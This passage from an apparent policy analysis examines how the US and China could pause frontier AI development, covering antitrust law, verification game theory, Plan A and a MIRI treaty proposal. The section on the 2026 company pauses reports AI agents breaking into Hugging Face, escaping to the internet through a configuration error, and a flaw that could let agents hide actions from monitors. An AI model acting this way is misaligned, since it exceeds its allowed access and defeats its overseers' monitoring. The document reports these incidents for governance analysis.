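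A ban on publishing research would be much easier to challenge. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. If a pause allowed companies to publish their research, followers could keep learning from American papers during the talks.

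### Agreements between companies

Companies could avoid many of these legal problems by agreeing among themselves to slow down, as Amodei and others have urged. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to limit output by agreement. An agreement among rivals to delay better models could violate it, and a good motive is not enough to excuse a violation. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

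Companies that lose such cases may have to pay three times the damage they caused. This may be why Anthropic, in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

An administration can also use antitrust law against cooperation it dislikes. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California on stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation. It closed the case in early 2020 without taking action.

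The Defense Production Act may offer a way around the antitrust problem. A president who finds a threat to national defence can approve a voluntary agreement among competitors, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not work. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The agreement took effect about three months after the first public meeting.

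Officials could prepare a voluntary agreement for AI companies before talks begin and activate it when China accepts a pause. It would bind only the companies that joined, but OpenAI and Anthropic have said they support some form of coordinated slowdown. A company that stayed out could gain on the others, so the government would probably need a stronger power in reserve.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is much weaker than this. It requires internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but no court can enforce these requirements, though Trump called the accord morally binding. Because it sets no limit on the pace of development, it is safer under antitrust law but cannot hold the companies still. The auditors could one day help to check a pause if they could see records of how each company uses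 its chips.

### The company pauses of 2026

No government ordered the research halts that AI companies made in 2026. After OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

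OpenAI kept doing smaller training runs and other research in the meantime. It said the delays had been very costly and that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the lost progress from a long halt would hurt it far more than the computing bills.

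Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By early September both companies had largely restarted, according to the Center for American Progress.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause covered training of its most capable models and much of their internal use. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October.

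On 22 October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

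These episodes are good evidence that a company can stop much of its research quickly, but not that it would stay stopped for the sake of diplomacy. The companies paused to make repairs, chose what to pause, and restarted when they judged the repairs good enough. All the pauses were also much shorter than the four months American and Chinese officials took to hold their first meeting after the May summit.

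OpenAI also announced the October restart late, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published 22 days after training had resumed. If a follower restarted secretly during a mutual pause and nobody noticed for 22 days, it would close about 11% of the gap in Gan's example. A government could require companies to report a restart in advance, but companies that pause voluntarily have no such duty.

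### Beijing's hold on its companies

China's AI rules also leave development mostly alone. Its generative AI measures, in effect since August 2023, require many AI services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register. They expressly exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore follow these rules and still train a much stronger model in private.

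The Chinese government relies less on written rules than the American one. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2018 they approved no new video games for about nine months, and they did the same from July 2021. The games companies had little choice but to wait, and Beijing needed no new law and had little need to worry about lawsuits.

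A similar freeze could probably hold back new Chinese AI services within days. But game studios kept working on new titles while they waited for approval, and AI developers could do the same with new models.

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining, which is done in warehouses full of specialised chips, is a less reassuring precedent. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell to zero that summer, then returned to about a fifth by January 2022. Many miners had probably continued in secret. AI developers would be easier to watch because there are fewer of them and they need larger sites. But they are also much more valuable to the state, and local officials might protect them.

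A Chinese halt also wouldn't stop developers around the world from improving the open-weight models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others have already released. Neither Beijing nor Washington can recall those models, so an agreement would have to focus on the companies able to train much stronger ones.

### Proving it to the other side

Each government would have to know what its AI companies were doing before it could prove their compliance to the other. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, notes that OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days in July. OpenAI traced a break-in to its agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. If OpenAI didn't know what its systems were doing, the government could hardly have vouched for them.

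CAISI, the US office that tests AI models, has about 30 staff and has received around $30 million since 2024, according to Rasser. IFP proposes at least $84 million a year and a government-industry consortium to develop verification tools and build a data centre that outsiders could fully check. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models, but only from January 2028.

China could confirm an American order more easily than the United States could confirm a Chinese one. Anthropic announced the June directive on the day it arrived, Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and a customer sued within two weeks. Chinese companies rarely challenge their government this openly, so Washington might have to rely on official statements and its own intelligence. American openness also has a drawback in negotiations, because Chinese officials could follow the lawsuits that might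 overturn the order.

Washington could make its promises easier to check by publishing the rules it already applies. The testing framework set up under the June executive order is still secret, and several groups have sued to make it public. Beijing can't judge whether rules it hasn't seen would restrain American companies.

The incident channel that the two presidents agreed on in September might help, since a government that reports its companies' accidents promptly shows that it is watching them. But when Bessent described his plans for the dialogue on 10 November, he did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Even a working channel would reveal only what each government chose to report, so it could not replace inspecting data centres.

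## How long a mutual freeze can hold

If the United States and China both halt their companies' AI development and can prove it to each other, the capability gap stays the same for as long as both comply. A long freeze could still weaken the leader's position, because both countries would probably keep building data centres. A country that broke the agreement in its second year would have far more chips than on the first day, so it would need less time to reach the level where the leader stopped.

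In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind when the pause begins and would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the first day. If it complied for a year before cheating, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months. These figures assume that compute doubles every six months. Extending his equations to the end of a five-year pause shows that the follower would need just over a month.

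The response window is the time the leader has to discover the breakout and still restart before it loses its position. Gan takes it to be the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Because the window shrinks during the freeze, an inspection standard that is good enough at the start can fail later. If inspectors can find any secret programme within ten months, the leader is safe on the first day, but a follower that started cheating after a year would overtake the leader about six weeks before inspectors found the programme.

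### When both sides would keep the agreement

Gan measures monitoring by m, the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme if there was one. If m is 0.05, they would take 20 months on average to find it. With a response window of w months, their chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−m × w).

The first step is to work out what a cheater can expect. In the payoffs given earlier, a country gets 2.5 if both sides pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and nobody responds, and 1.0 in a race. A cheater that inspectors discover in time ends up in a race, because the other side restarts. Its average payoff is therefore

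payoff from cheating = 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−m × w)

The second step is deterrence. Complying is at least as good as cheating if this payoff is no higher than 2.5, which means

m × w ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383

So if the window halves, the inspectors have to be twice as likely to find something in any given month.

The third step is to check whether the two countries would accept this monitoring. Gan assumes that it lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. A country that refuses to sign gets 1.0 from the race, so it will sign only if its payoff from signing, 2.5 − 27 × m, is at least 1.0. That limits m to about 0.0556.

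Gan's critical window is 6.89 months. If the response window is longer than this, both countries can afford enough monitoring to deter cheating. In his example, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
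| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would be left with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Both would refuse to renew the freeze, even though the visible gap between their systems had not changed.

At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence gives inspectors only a 32% chance of finding a secret programme in time. That makes cheating no better than complying on average, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Few governments would accept that risk to their security. To cut the chance of success to 10%, the two sides would need six times as much monitoring, and by Gan's formulas they would pay for it only if it cost less than about 30% of what he assumes.

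### What lengthens or shortens the freeze

The next table shows how the end date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both sides would renew |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never stable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
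| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of strategic control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never stable |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries, so each is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspectors. The research still helps overall as long as checking it raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%. The model can't give a date later than the one for cheaper monitoring, because Gan's pause lasts 36 months and after month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before it ended.

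The last row matters most for the United States, because export controls might fail or China might make better chips. Such a follower would catch up in only 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough for the agreement to at least begin. Closely matched rivals therefore need good inspection technology before they can sign an agreement, while a leader with a large advantage can start with less.

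So far only the follower's window has been shrinking. Gan holds the leader's temptation to cheat constant by assuming the follower always has 12 months to respond to an American breakout. If that response time also shrinks as American compute grows, the agreement ends at month 12.4.

These dates come from a November 2026 preprint by one economist, Gan, who chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration. They also depend on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. If Gan replaces his chosen risks with those from his simulated scenario, where a race is about 80% likely to end in catastrophe, the agreement is stable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, it is stable for just the first few days, because the two sides gain too little from pausing to cover the cost of inspectors.

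The model also treats each review of the agreement separately. Governments that foresaw the agreement lapsing at month 19 might start preparing for a race well before then. Even when an agreement is feasible, racing is also a stable outcome, since each side will race if it expects the other to. Gan leaves out false alarms and counts only the resources that monitoring uses. But inspections can also help a rival by revealing secrets, which some political scientists think is a main reason arms control agreements are rare.

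### What a longer freeze would do to the risk

The simulated risks give both countries a reason to prolong a mutual pause. In Gan's scenario, which takes 18 months at full speed, a 12-month mutual pause with safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone. But a leader pausing alone has to end its pause then or the follower overtakes it, whereas a mutual pause can continue. A 24-month mutual pause cuts the risk to 7%, and a 36-month one cuts it to 2.3%. If the scenario takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 26%.

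The 7% figure, like the 29%, depends on the assumption that the danger ends as soon as one country has AI that surpasses human scientists. If both programmes run to the end after the pause, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk, because the follower learns about safety more slowly and its systems are still dangerous when it restarts. A freeze does much more good if it makes the follower careful than if it only delays two careless programmes, which is another argument for requiring matched safety research in the agreement.

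Two years is also longer than the 18.9 months for which Gan's basic agreement holds. To bring the risk down to 7%, the two governments would need cheaper monitoring, matched safety research or another way to keep the response window open. The two most detailed plans for a long freeze do this differently.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a course for AI development called Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

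Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still sign an agreement. They would first take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. Then they would trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use. The forecasters think the governments could find 98.5% of these. Both the new chips and the traced ones would go into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect.

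Under the deal, both countries keep training stronger models in the early 2030s, within a shared ceiling that they raise at the same rate. They then hold capabilities at the top human level and use large numbers of these AIs, confined to guarded data centres, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Plan A's supporters argue against waiting for decades. They say that agreements break down and that chips and methods improve until even a university could train a dangerous model, at which point nobody could tell who was cheating. In 2023, for example, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds that a permanent pause gives secret projects more time to succeed.

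How much a secret project could do depends on how many chips it has hidden. *Additional research for Plan A*, an AI Futures Project post on open questions, estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it started a year before the deal. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, before allowing for the chance that the United States would find them.

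In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks as a pause goes on, because a cheating country can use its growing stock of chips. If auditors watched all the large data centres, a cheater could use only its hidden chips, and their number might not grow. With the follower's compute held constant, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months, however long the pause has lasted.

Hidden chips might still be enough for a breakout. Gan's follower does its own research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, and gets the rest of its progress from copying. A project at the top of the AI Futures Project's range would have roughly that much compute, yet Astral Codex Ten reports that it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The ten-year estimate is for the cheater in Plan A, which has to go well beyond top human level to superintelligence, whereas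 Gan's follower only has to match a leader that has stopped. A government that couldn't tolerate a rival with equal systems should worry about Gan's shorter estimate.

A country could also break the deal openly, by expelling the auditors and using its declared data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan makes this more dangerous, because it holds back software progress while compute keeps growing. A project that used the forbidden methods on that much compute might build superintelligence within a week. If each government fears that the other will do this, each has a reason to do it first.

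According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI Futures Project would deter cheating with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal fails, the countries destroy the new chips, having installed kill switches or placed the data centres in third countries beforehand. If this worked in a crisis, a country would not gain by breaking out of the deal. But a government would have to accept that its rival could wipe out a large part of its economy, and a cheating country would presumably start by disabling the switches.

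In the post on open questions, the AI Futures Project concedes that a version of the plan could limit compute instead of algorithms, and that this would be easier to enforce. It prefers to let compute grow because algorithms leak to secret projects and chips don't, so a larger declared stock of chips makes any hidden stock less important. The drawback is that more chips would also make an open breakout faster.

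### The superintelligence agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to stop much earlier. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and could do smaller ones freely. The ban would rule out training even models that are already old, such as DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

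Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take a week to reach the threshold for approval and two years to reach the threshold for the ban. The AI Futures Project's middle estimate is 1.5 million hidden chips, which could pass the ban threshold in under an hour, even at a quarter of full speed. So the agreement depends on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones.

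*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how a mutual freeze might work. Countries would have 120 days to move their large clusters into declared facilities, which inspectors should be able to reach within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. A new agency would review medium-sized training runs and could pause any that looked worrying. If it didn't answer an application within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

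The most contentious part is a ban on research that would make AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think the ban is unavoidable, because better methods have cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, though this is much less reliable than counting chips.

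Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until years of safety research had succeeded, which might take decades. They admit that a pause of about five years could greatly reduce the risk, but doubt it would be enough. They also worry that letting countries keep their chips leaves too little time to respond to a breakout. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need ten years or more to rebuild. They chose to let countries keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

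The proposal starts with confidence-building and transparency measures and adds limits as support for them grows, much as arms control treaties did, so a government need not accept everything at once. The incident channel and the exchange of testing practices that American and Chinese officials have discussed would fit the first stage. But delay weakens the plan. The paper warns that once AI can do much of AI research, governments would have to control how companies use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic reports that its models lead about a quarter of its research work, so that point may be close.

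The two designs also treat disputes differently. The MIRI proposal has an executive council, led at first by the United States and China. In a reply to the critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a member of the Plan A team said they had deliberately left disputes to case-by-case bargaining.

### What happens to the lead

Both plans would erase the leader's lead, whereas in Gan's model the gap stays frozen. Under Plan A, the two countries' developers would work under one ceiling and publish their research. Astral Codex Ten expects China to find the plan attractive partly because China is losing the race and the deal would enforce a tie. Under the MIRI agreement, all developers would have to stay below a limit that Chinese companies passed long ago. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among that agreement's drawbacks.

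An American president would therefore sign only if the risk of a race seemed high enough to justify accepting a tie. But a follower with equal standing has less reason to cheat than one that a treaty keeps in second place, so the agreement would be more likely to hold.

### What inspectors could check today

Under either plan, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is secretly improving the methods. They are closest to knowing the first. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, says that the things governments could verify now or soon include the amount of compute, its rough location and how much of it goes to training. It adds that only a few companies have enough compute to matter.

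It's harder to tell whether a chip is training a new model or running a finished one for customers (inference). One approach relies on the large amount of data that chips must exchange during training. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to sending 10 megabytes a second, which may be enough for answering customers, one full update to a model with a trillion parameters would take over a day to send. But newer training methods exchange updates much less often and could avoid much of this delay.

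Another approach is to record the data that passes between chips and check samples of it. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes doing this with devices called network taps. The operator commits to its records in advance so it can't alter them later, and inspectors pick some at random to run again on isolated computers. If the answers match what an approved model would have produced, the chips were probably doing what the operator claimed. Because the operator can't predict which records the inspectors will pick, a small sample can catch large-scale cheating.

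Engineers have yet to show that this works in a large data centre. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes unsolved problems with splitting the optical signals and with making enough taps that can handle the traffic, and calls for pilots that start with inference. A computer that the inspectors trust might also leak the operator's methods or its customers' messages. Mathematical proofs that reveal only whether the operator's claim is true would avoid this, but producing one can take around a million times as much computing as the work it checks.

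Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants to groups working on these tools, estimates that they would take one to two years to build. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, which makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Plan A allows time for this by leaving six years between the deal and the pause. A freeze that began now would have to rely on satellite images, chip counts and inspectors living at the data centres, and in Gan's basic example it could lapse before the better tools were ready.
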